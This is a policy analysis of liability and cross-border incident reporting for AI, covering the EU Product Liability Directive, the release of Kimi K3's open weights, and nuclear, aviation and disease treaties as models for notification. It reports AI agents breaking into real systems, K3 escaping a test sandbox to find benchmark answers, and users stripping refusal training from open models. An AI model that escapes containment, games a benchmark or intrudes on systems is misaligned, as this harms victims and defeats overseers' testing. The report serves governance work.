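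For ordinary losses, strict liability for the developer seems the best starting point, provided the developer can recover money from a careless deployer. Compulsory insurance would make it more likely that claimants are paid. Making liability exclusive and capping it makes sense only for losses so large that no company could otherwise get insurance. The public should get something in return for accepting the cap, such as inspections and a fund for the claims it leaves unpaid.

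### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU has chosen strict liability for some of these losses. Member states must apply its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules.

The new directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal files. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider its cybersecurity and the effect of its ability to keep learning after release. The maker remains responsible for defects that arise while it controls the software, for example through updates.

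The family of the man with chest pain could sue the firm that built the hospital's chatbot and, if the underlying model was a defective component, the model's developer. The hospital would not be liable under the directive unless it had substantially modified the product, though it could still be liable for negligence under national law. If the developer had no base in the EU, the family could sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative, which would be easier than suing a company on another continent.

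Victims also get help proving their claims. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely. The maker can try to rebut these presumptions.

The directive would have changed the amount owed in a case like Tesla's. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, meaning each can be made to pay all of it, and the maker owes no less because someone else helped cause the damage. If a European court found the car defective, Tesla would have to pay the bystanders' full compensation and then try to recover part of it from McGee. It would probably still pay far less than in Florida, because most European countries do not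 award punitive damages and give much less for pain and suffering.

Tesla's argument that no other car had better technology would not be a sufficient defence by itself. The directive gives makers a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states can restrict this defence. The limits of Autopilot's braking were known, since Tesla warned drivers about them.

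The directive has significant gaps. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company whose servers an AI agent has broken into cannot. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or damage to property used only for professional purposes. It counts software as a product, but not the information in digital files, so there may be disputes over whether it covers harm from a chatbot's answers. A claim like British Columbia's would be hard to bring under the directive because it concerns a company's failure to call the police more than a defect in its software.

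The European Commission had proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help businesses as well as individuals bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a developer or deployer had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

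The withdrawal leaves fault-based claims to the separate laws of 27 countries. A European company attacked by another developer's agents would have to prove under one of those laws that the developer was careless, and might need the developer's logs to do so.

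## Kimi K3: models whose weights anyone can download

A court can order a developer to hand over logs only if the developer has them. OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on servers they control, so they have records of what the models did. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Anyone with enough computing power can then run or alter a copy, and the developer receives no records from it.

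Kimi K3, made by Moonshot AI in Beijing, is one of the largest models whose weights anyone can download. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot offered the model through its own service from 16 July 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face on 27 July, two weeks after Hugging Face had shut out OpenAI's agents. Willison (2026) noted that seven hosting providers were already selling access through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out.

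Its successor, K3.1 Pro, followed on 23 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with substantially more training. Moonshot published the new model's weights on 4 November, again on Hugging Face, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day.

### What Moonshot gave up

Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* recounts that Anthropic temporarily withdrew two models from all users in June, after a US order limited foreign access to them. Moonshot could do the same on its own service, but it cannot recall the copies of K3 that other people hold. It also cannot see what people do with those copies, cut off a user who misuses one, or patch them all when someone finds a flaw. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* stresses that these options are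 lost permanently.

A developer can release some safeguards with the weights, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests or publishing a monitoring tool alongside it. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that users can trivially disable external tools. Refusal training is not much more robust. Researchers tested 21 leading open-weight models and found that people could modify every one to bypass its protections, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

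The developer's loss of control is also much of the reason people want open weights. A hospital that runs its own copy keeps patient data on site, can adapt the model to its work, and doesn't have to worry that the developer will change or withdraw it. Safety researchers need weights for some kinds of study. Open models can also be cheaper. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that got about as far. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations check and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This seems right, although low prices also help attackers.

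AISI also estimated that the leading open-weight models it tested were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap holds, hacking capabilities that closed developers restrict with filters will be available without those filters within months, and defenders have about that long to prepare.

### The last chance to prevent harm

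Most of what a developer can do about a downloaded copy, it has to do before anyone downloads it. Moonshot's main step with K3.1 Pro was to remove cyber-related material from the training data and from the practice environments, while keeping general coding skills. It then compared the result with a similar version trained without the cuts, using its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

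| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Even so, the released model solved well over twice as many tasks as K3. Moonshot kept the general coding skills, which are probably a large part of what hacking requires, so filtering out the obvious material can have only a limited effect.

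Filtering does have one advantage over refusal training, in that there is no refusal for a user to remove. Someone could train the missing material back in, but they would need data, skill and computing power. Moonshot deserves credit for making the cuts and publishing the comparison.

Moonshot's stated aim is weaker. It wants to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). This rule allows a developer to release anything no more dangerous than what is already available, so the limit rises whenever a less careful competitor releases something stronger.

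Governments can also test a model before its weights are released. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 while Moonshot was still hosting it. CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July, four days before the weights were released. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The testers could run only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted. Neither government had legal authority over a release by a company in Beijing.

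Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after offering the model as a service, and K3.1 Pro's weights after 12 days. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends using staged access to watch how people use a model before opening it further. Less than two weeks is too short for much of this monitoring.

### The six duties for a downloaded copy

Suppose the courier firm whose agent wiped a hospital group's booking system had run that agent on its own machines, using a version of K3.1 Pro that a stranger had altered to refuse less and uploaded to Hugging Face.

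| Duty | Who can carry it out | What nobody can do |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Moonshot before release, the stranger when altering the model, the courier firm when setting up the agent | Correct a flaw in every copy |
| Detect | The courier firm and the hospitals | See the same fault recurring across unconnected users |
| Report | The courier firm and the hospitals | Reach everyone who runs the same version |
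| Contain | The courier firm for its own copy, Hugging Face for further downloads | Stop the copies already in use |
| Investigate | Police or a regulator, with the courier firm's logs | Get logs from an operator they cannot identify |
| Repair | Whoever is liable for the money, Moonshot or the stranger for a better version | Make users install it |

Detection falls almost entirely on the operator. In August the testing organisation Frontier Security disclosed that K3 had reached the internet from a sandbox through a configuration flaw during a cyber test in Britain (OECD, *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox*, 2026). The model searched for the benchmark's answers. Frontier Security's advice, as summarised in Paganini's *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*, is to block network access by default and to check the agent's commands and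 traffic instead of trusting its score. A testing organisation can do this, but the courier firm might have nobody who knows how.

Misuse is easier to stop if the courier firm rents access from a hosting company, which can monitor use and close accounts. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats distribution platforms and downstream deployers as the main remaining points of control, because they can monitor usage and check who their customers are. Moonshot also has some influence over large hosts. K3's licence requires model-hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million over 12 months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. That clause is presumably about money, but the agreement could also require hosts to keep logs, act on warnings and report incidents. It would not cover a copy of K3 that the courier firm runs on its own machines.

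Hugging Face could ask for a contact address with each download of a very capable model and use it to send out warnings. People who got the file from someone else would miss these warnings, but they would reach many careful businesses, which are the ones likely to act on them.

An open model is in one respect easier to investigate than a closed one. METR could not run the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, but anyone can download K3.1 Pro and try to reproduce what the courier firm's agent did, without asking Moonshot. To test the altered version, investigators would need the firm's copy. If they have only an unlabelled file, techniques exist for inferring which base model it came from. They would still depend on the firm for the agent's instructions and logs, which a small company may not have kept.

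The hospitals' worst problem is getting compensation. The courier firm can pay only a fraction of the loss, the stranger may be anonymous, and Moonshot will argue that it neither ran nor altered this copy. European law can treat whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, but the hospitals first have to identify that person.

All of this assumes that the operator wants to avoid harm. In June researchers showed in a sealed laboratory that freely available models could power self-spreading malware, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*. They told national security bodies before publishing and removed details that could help an attacker. A criminal who ran such malware would not report it or switch it off, so the deployer's duties would pass to the police and the owners of every exposed device.

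The demonstration used relatively small models that were already public, so stricter rules for the next Kimi model would do nothing about this danger. Nicolas Papernot, who led the work, does not want open models withdrawn and expects the solutions to involve releasing more of them.

### Should the duties rest on whoever runs the model?

The case for holding the deployer, or whoever altered the model, responsible is that they made the choices that mattered. Moonshot did not pick the courier firm's task, give the agent its access or remove its refusals. If Moonshot had to pay for everything strangers did with its weights, it would probably stop publishing them, and the hospital that wanted to keep its data on site would lose a useful option. BSA's principle that each company should answer for what it can control supports the same conclusion.

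The objection to a rule aimed only at downstream companies is that some safety work is possible only during training. The courier firm cannot remove hacking material from a data set it has never seen. Fast Company Middle East compares such a rule to requiring restaurants to inspect every ingredient while requiring nothing of their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how this could happen. A developer first chooses how much safety to build in, then a downstream firm adds more, and they share the revenue. In a simple version, the product earns 4 for each unit of total safety, the two companies split this equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Each then earns 2 per unit and adds one unit, because any more would cost it more than it brings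 in.

| Rule | Developer adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Product must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.60 | 0.36 |
| Developer must add 1.2 and product must reach 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

If only the downstream firm has to meet a safety floor of 1.8, the developer can do nothing and still collect its half, because the firm has to reach 1.8 anyway. The firm accepts this because it still makes a small profit, and the product ends up less safe than it would have been with no rule. When both companies face a suitable requirement, the product is safer and both earn more, since each can count on the other's contribution. In the full model the companies also bargain over the split, and Laufer and colleagues find that regulating the downstream firm alone still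 backfires in a wide range of settings.

The result does not fully apply to K3. It assumes that the developer would invest something in safety even without the rule, because it receives a share of the downstream revenue. Moonshot gets no share from a courier firm that downloads the weights for free, so a weak rule on that firm can neither reduce nor create this incentive. Moonshot must have had other reasons for filtering K3.1 Pro, perhaps its reputation, its paid service or pressure from governments. The argument for a direct duty on the developer is therefore stronger for free weights than for a paid service.

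Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that developers should have to reduce a model's risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish its weights. It concedes that some of the most disturbing incidents have involved closed models. This is a fair point in Moonshot's favour, since OpenAI had every power that Moonshot gave up and did not use it in May or June. But the comparison is uneven, because OpenAI and Anthropic found many of their incidents by searching their own records, and nobody can search the records of every copy of K3.

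Responsibility is best divided at the point of release. Before release, the developer should test the model with its refusals removed, as a hostile user would remove them, and give outside testers enough time to finish. After release, anyone who alters or runs a copy should be responsible for how they change or use it. The evidence a developer should have to provide before release is still unsettled. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced weights, and proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Only China could readily enforce such a standard on Moonshot. Baptista reports that in October China proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware, but it is unclear whether they would apply to publishing the weights of a general-purpose model.

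### Reports that do not come from the developer

The American state laws and the EU's code of practice rely on the developer to report incidents, which fails when the developer cannot know about them. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, anticipated part of the problem in her memo on signing the RAISE Act, which Longterm Wiki reproduces. If an unaffiliated third party has modified a model, the developer may describe in its incident report the limitations this places on it. That is fair to the developer, but the state would still learn very little about the incident.

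Matias and Zhang propose collecting reports from across the deployment supply chain instead. They note that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. They also want strong rules for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest, because a hosting company has customers to protect, and a deployer that altered a model may be reporting its own mistake.

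The AI Incident Database already accepts submissions from the public, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that some harms with diffuse effects will come to light only if the people affected report them. New York's new office must also take reports from the public, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. But the report has to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. A hospital administrator whose booking system has been wiped has no way to know whether a model deceived its developer, and would do better with a form that asked only what happened, when, and which systems were involved.

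Somebody would then have to match the reports. If a hospital in Leeds and a port in Rotterdam describe similar break-ins, and the two operators' logs show the same altered version of K3.1 Pro, a public body could ask Hugging Face to take that version down, ask hosting companies to look for it, and tell Moonshot, which might otherwise never find out. Deployers would have to record exactly which version they run, for example by keeping the file's digital fingerprint. Keeping this record is a small burden compared with monitoring an agent, and a victim who sees only the intrusion cannot provide it.

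## Nuclear, aviation and disease treaties as precedents

No treaty on AI obliges Britain and the Netherlands to share information if a hospital in Leeds and a port in Rotterdam report break-ins by the same altered model. Governments have accepted duties to share information about nuclear accidents, air crashes and outbreaks of disease. Those duties are more specific than due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps but doesn't identify whom it must notify.

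### Chernobyl, 26 to 28 April 1986

At about 1.30am on 26 April 1986, an explosion destroyed the fourth reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not warn the countries downwind. On the morning of 28 April, a monitor at the Forsmark power station in Sweden detected radioactivity on staff walking past it. Jensen and Lindhe describe in *Monitoring the fallout* how defence researchers established that the material came from a reactor and not a bomb, and how calculations of the wind's path pointed towards Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. The Swedes first suspected a Lithuanian plant, which was much closer to Sweden than Chernobyl.

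A weather station in north-eastern Poland raised the alarm the same day, though the Polish authorities kept the news from the public for many hours, according to Polskie Radio. Moscow denied for six hours that anything had happened, Time reported. At 9pm, more than 67 hours after the explosion, a newsreader on Soviet television read a four-sentence statement.

The Soviet leadership had discussed an announcement that day. According to the record of the CPSU Politburo (1986), the Communist Party's highest committee, Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a statement quickly, and Anatoly Dobrynin remarked that the Americans would notice the cloud anyway. In the record, only Andrei Gromyko suggested telling foreign governments, and he had in mind "our friends", because they bought Soviet nuclear equipment. Gorbachev replied that the Soviet public should be told first. By then the cloud had reached Vilnius,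 and nobody in the record proposed warning Sweden or anyone else in its path.

### The two conventions of 1986

Five months to the day after the Chernobyl explosion, governments adopted two treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear safety and inspections. The treaties cover warnings and help, respectively, while separate treaties deal with compensation. *Overview of the International Legal Framework*, by Rautenbach, Tonhauser and Wetherall, says the negotiation took four months, which it calls unprecedented.

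That speed depended on earlier work. An attempt at a treaty on emergency help had failed in the 1960s. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, governments wrote voluntary guidelines, partly because they expected a binding treaty to take too long and thought the guidelines might be useful if they ever negotiated one. When Chernobyl made a treaty urgent, they could start from these guidelines, which dated from 1984 and 1985. The voluntary American practices on "control incidents" could eventually give negotiators a similar starting point for an AI treaty.

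The duty to warn, in the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), applies when three conditions are met:

- The accident involves a facility or activity of the state, or of a person or company under its jurisdiction or control.
- Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to.
- The release has crossed a border or may do so, and could matter for radiological safety in another state.

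The state must then notify the IAEA and any countries that are or may be affected "forthwith". The first notice gives the nature, time and, where appropriate, place of the accident. The state sends details of the cause, the quantity released and the weather as they become available, so it cannot wait for its investigation to finish before giving notice. The IAEA passes the warning on to other governments. Every party must also keep a contact point that is always available, unlike Services Australia's mailbox.

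The convention's trigger covers releases that are likely and effects that are only possible, while the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm or an actual breach. But the convention leaves a lot to the judgement of the state that had the accident. It doesn't define how much radiation matters to a neighbour or how many hours "forthwith" allows. A state may also opt out of binding dispute settlement.

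Weapons were the hardest subject. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl's Legacy*, the great powers opposed a duty to report radioactivity from atmospheric weapons tests. Under the final text, states "may" report accidents outside the main duty. But the five recognised nuclear powers accepted an obligation to report all accidents, which Rautenbach and colleagues read as including those at military facilities.

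Giving help is also voluntary under the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). Any party can ask for help, even if the accident happened elsewhere, and the state it asks must promptly decide whether it can provide it. The country receiving help directs the work on its own territory. Unless it has opted out, it also protects foreign helpers from lawsuits, except those over wilful misconduct.

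An AI treaty would need a different rule on lawsuits. After the Medicare breach, the people best able to help Australia worked for OpenAI, the company that had caused it. Protection from lawsuits would make sense for engineers sent by an uninvolved laboratory, but OpenAI should not get immunity for the breach by helping to explain it.

### How the nuclear system has worked

The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* page lists 136 parties, including the United States, China and Russia, and its page on the assistance convention lists 131. Cameron, in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl*, attributes the treaties to a common interest that all governments with nuclear plants could see. An accident in one country damages public confidence in reactors everywhere, so even a state with a good safety record has reason to want its neighbours to be careful.

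The IAEA also made the treaties practical. It runs a 24-hour centre, writes manuals for the officials who send and receive notices, and holds exercises, including one in 2005 that simulated a serious accident at a Romanian plant. AI has little of this. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a record of a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, finds that many organisations have response plans they have never tested.

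The threshold for the duty to warn is the system's weak point. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, and no government reported an accident. Scientists from many countries later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Russia denied that the plant was the source. The levels over Europe were too low to endanger health, so even a government that knew about a leak could have argued that it had no duty to warn.

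The duty does not cover near misses. In August 1986, while governments were still negotiating the convention, the German state of Saarland complained that France had been slow to report a fire at a nuclear site six miles from the border. The French said the fire was minor and was out in 15 minutes. A law journal note, *Chernobyl: Its Implications for International Atomic Energy Regulation*, soon recommended amending the convention to cover incidents as well as accidents. An AI treaty with the same threshold would not have covered OpenAI's message boards in May, when no outside victim was known.

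### Who investigates an air crash

International aviation has had common rules for investigating accidents since 1951. They are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The current edition is ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024). States must follow the annex's standards or notify ICAO that their practices differ. Since 26 November 2026, the annex has also covered certain remotely piloted aircraft.

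Annex 13 starts from the fact that almost any crash involves several countries. The state of occurrence is where the crash happened, and the state of registry is where the aircraft is registered. The state of the operator is where the airline has its main place of business, a role that matters mostly when an aircraft is leased or chartered. The states of design and manufacture have jurisdiction over the companies that designed and assembled the aircraft.

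The state of occurrence notifies the others and leads the investigation, though it may delegate it. Each of the others can appoint a representative, and the manufacturer's engineers often join as advisers. If the state of occurrence neither investigates nor delegates, the others may ask to take over, in a fixed order beginning with the state of registry. If the state of occurrence doesn't answer within 30 days, the state that asked should investigate with whatever information it has.

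The rules also cover near misses. When an accident was highly probable but didn't happen, the state where the event occurred must investigate if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kilograms. ICAO reasons that such an event differs from an accident "only in the result".

### An AI agent under Annex 13

Singapore has compared AI incidents with aviation. The table below illustrates how aviation's roles might carry over to AI, though no treaty assigns them there. Suppose an American company trains a model, a Canadian firm builds it into an agent, and a German logistics company runs the agent, which breaks into a Kenyan hospital's computers.

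| Role in aviation | Closest equivalent for the agent | State in the example | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Where the system it entered is located | Kenya | Australia |
| Registry | None, because no country registers agents | None | None |
| Operator | Where the deployer is based | Germany | United States |
| Design | Where the developer trained the model | United States | United States |
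| Manufacture | Where the integrator built the finished agent | Canada | United States |

Kenya would lead the investigation. The other three countries could each send a representative and would have to give Kenya any relevant information they had about the agent. That would be a large improvement on Australia's position in September, when it depended on whatever OpenAI chose to explain.

Aviation's notification rule fits AI particularly well. The country where an incident happens normally sends the notice, but if it doesn't know about a near miss, the country where the aircraft is registered or the operator's country must send it. Australia did not know that an AI agent had entered the Medicare portal. Under an equivalent rule, the United States would have had to tell Australia once it knew. The treaty would therefore work only if each country also required its own companies to report incidents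 to the government.

Other parts of the aviation system transfer badly to AI. The country that leads a crash investigation has most of the evidence on its own territory, so control of the wreckage gives it much of what it needs. But most of the evidence of an AI break-in is in records that the deployer or developer keeps abroad, so an AI version would need to place a firm duty on the deployer's or developer's home state to preserve those records and hand them over.

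Without a register of AI agents, it can be hard to tell who is responsible for one. An aircraft carries marks that identify who is answerable for it, but the Kenyan hospital may see only a stolen login. Registering every agent would be unworkable because people start and stop millions of them. It would be more realistic to register the companies that run the most capable models and require their agents to identify themselves to the sites they visit, though this would do little about agents that hide their identity.

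### Finding the cause without assigning blame

Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents. The investigation must be separate from any proceedings over blame or liability, and the investigating body must be independent of the aviation authorities.

Despite this separation, prosecutors and victims can still pursue a case with their own experts. However, some of the investigators' material is protected, including witness statements, cockpit voice recordings and private medical information. A designated authority can release it only if it finds that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones. A pilot who admits a mistake to investigators therefore has good protection, but the authority could still release the statement.

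In the Hugging Face attack, this would have let the on-call staff explain to an investigator why they advised against stopping the run on 27 June, without those explanations going straight to the lawyers suing their employer. The Future Society's participants reported that punitive rules discourage disclosure, while purely voluntary ones lead to underreporting of serious harm. Aviation avoids part of this dilemma by making the investigation compulsory and protecting what people tell investigators.

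The arrangement fails when the state leading the investigation is a suspect. In January 2020, Iran's armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied it for three days. It then led the investigation because the crash happened on its territory, and Canada, which had lost dozens of citizens, rejected the final report as inadequate. An AI treaty should let an affected state ask for another investigator when the government leading the investigation also ran the agent. Britain, for example, ran the agent in its institute's July test.

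Aviation companies also have unusually strong commercial reasons to cooperate. Airlines need permission to land abroad, manufacturers sell the same aircraft to dozens of countries, and passengers avoid aircraft types they believe are unsafe. A fault found in Kenya matters in Germany because the same aircraft type flies there. Large AI models are similar, since a flaw in one reaches all its customers. But an AI developer can sell to most of the world without first proving to a foreign regulator that its model is safe, so it risks less by not reporting a flaw.

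### Four questions about an outbreak

The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries and operate through the World Health Organization (WHO). By 2002, the previous version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so it did not require China to report SARS, a new and often deadly respiratory disease that appeared in Guangdong that November. China first reported the outbreak to the WHO in February 2003, after rumours had reached the organisation. SARS killed nearly 800 people. Governments adopted much broader regulations in 2005, which took effect in 2007.

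A few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, always require notice. For other events, national officials go through four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. Officials have 48 hours to assess reports of urgent events, so notification can take three days from the time the national authorities hear of one. That doesn't include the time a local hospital takes to tell them.

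The test works even before anyone has identified the disease, which makes it attractive for AI. The following adaptation is again only an illustration.

| Question adapted to AI | OpenAI's message boards, late May | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harm serious? | No | No |
| Is the behaviour unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Yes |
| Could it happen in other countries? | Yes, some agents had reached the internet | Yes, OpenAI could run similar agents against any public website |
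| Are other states likely to restrict the model? | Unlikely while it is secret | Possibly |
| Report required? | Yes | Yes |

Both events would qualify, although neither came close to meeting California's definition of a critical safety incident. If OpenAI had told the US government about Medicare on 12 August, when its security team had documented the breach, American officials would have had until 15 August to send a notice. But almost any strange behaviour by a widely used model would also get two yeses, so a workable version would need a further condition, for example that the agent had reached a system outside its operator's control.

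### Why states report late

A short deadline has not ended late reporting. On 31 December 2019, the WHO learned about cases of pneumonia in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, although the regulations require at least an initial reply within 24 hours. That day, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease. A government can report only what its local officials are willing to pass on. OpenAI had a similar problem with its message boards.

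Governments also have economic reasons to delay reporting an outbreak. When India had an outbreak of plague in 1994, other countries cancelled flights and refused Indian goods, at an estimated cost of up to about $2 billion. On 24 November 2021, South Africa told the WHO about the coronavirus variant later named Omicron. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries the next day, and the EU and the United States followed, against the WHO's advice. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill at genetic sequencing. Dutch laboratories later found the variant in samples taken several days before South Africa's report.

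The losses from reporting are immediate and fall mostly on the country that reports, while the benefits go to everyone else. If a country waits, the outbreak may also end before anyone notices. The regulations try to change this in two ways. First, countries must not restrict travel and trade more than necessary, and must explain measures that significantly interfere with traffic. But nobody can fine countries that break these rules, as southern Africa found. Second, the WHO can act on news reports and other unofficial sources, ask a government to confirm them, and in some circumstances share the information even if the government won't cooperate. This second method has worked better. It makes concealment less likely to succeed, so governments have less to gain from trying it.

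An AI treaty would run into the same fears. A developer that admits a break-in may lose foreign customers, and its home state may lose exports and influence. Other governments could agree to limit any restriction to the model version and use involved, publish their reasons and set a date for review. A government with a competing developer at home would be tempted to ignore that agreement. A body that can act on reports from victims and researchers would therefore be more valuable than a promise to limit restrictions.

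### Whether AI incidents are too easy to hide

The most serious objection to all three precedents is that they deal with incidents that have detectable physical effects. Radiation crosses borders and sets off alarms, crashed aircraft leave wreckage, and infected people eventually fall ill. An AI agent, however, can enter a server, read files and leave without anyone noticing.

| | Nuclear accident | Air crash | Outbreak | AI break-in |
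|---|---|---|---|---|
| How others can find out | Radiation monitors | Missing aircraft and wreckage | Patients and laboratories abroad | The victim's logs, if someone reads them |
| Commercial reason to cooperate | One accident harms the whole industry | Airlines and makers need foreign markets | Weak, because reporting costs trade | Mixed, because rivals may gain |
| Agency that receives notices | IAEA | ICAO | WHO | None |
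| Protection for those who report | None in the notification convention | Strong for witness statements | Limits on trade and travel bans, poorly observed | Patchy national rules |

Tracing is also hard. The Future Society finds that investigators often cannot tell which system was involved, how someone had modified it or where else it is running. Confidentiality clauses between companies can keep them from seeing each other's data. Sidhu and colleagues add that the memory systems agents use may not let investigators properly reconstruct what happened.

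Supporters of a treaty can reply that the older hazards were not naturally visible either. Sweden could confirm the fallout quickly because it had set up about 25 monitoring stations at the end of the 1950s out of concern about weapons tests. Investigators can reconstruct a flight because regulators made airlines carry recorders. Agents' logs could serve the same purpose, and the large developers already keep them, which is how Anthropic found its January break-in. Outsiders also discovered several of the 2026 incidents, including the hijacked German wiki, without the developer's help.

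This reply is convincing for companies that run their own models, which were responsible for most of the known cases. There are only a few such companies, they have records, and their home states can make them keep those records and report. The reply is much weaker for secret government operations. States would probably leave these out of any treaty, as they left weapons tests out of the duty to report in 1986.

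It also fails for altered copies of open-weight models. If a criminal group runs one from rented servers, the home state of the original developer has nothing to report, and the country hosting the servers may not know they exist. The health regulations have a partial answer, because a country must also tell the WHO within 24 hours of learning about certain risks outside its territory. Under a similar rule for AI, the first government to find an altered model in use would have to warn the others, even if nobody yet knew who was running it.

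## The September 2026 call by 22 countries and the case for cooperation

Governments have no treaty on AI incidents like the ones they made for nuclear accidents and outbreaks of disease. Twenty-two countries took a much smaller step in September 2026 with a one-page statement, organised by Finland and Norway, calling on governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. The statement isn't binding and leaves the details open. Other governments, international bodies and companies have since suggested some.

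### What the call asks for

By the middle of September, Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, was contacting other leaders about warnings from AI researchers. If three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, he argued, the government would have stepped in, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched the statement on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) mentions AI systems that had recently got past testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission. It makes three requests:

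- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
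- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The first request is slightly muddled because it asks companies to make testing mandatory, which only a law can do, and the call doesn't ask governments to pass one. It also focuses on testing before release, although the worst break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. More testing without better isolation could lead to more break-ins.

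The request about incidents is a single phrase that does not define "serious", set a deadline or name anyone to receive the reports. These gaps could matter to Australia, whose prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed the call. It appeared two days after his office learned of the Medicare breach, but that breach, in which an agent read some non-sensitive files, might not count as a serious incident. The proposed institution has a similar limitation, because states would meet when a model became capable enough, not necessarily when one had done something alarming.

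### Who signed it

News reports give different numbers of signatories, partly because the list grew. The 22 leaders who signed at the launch represented 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day, and by late October there were 22.

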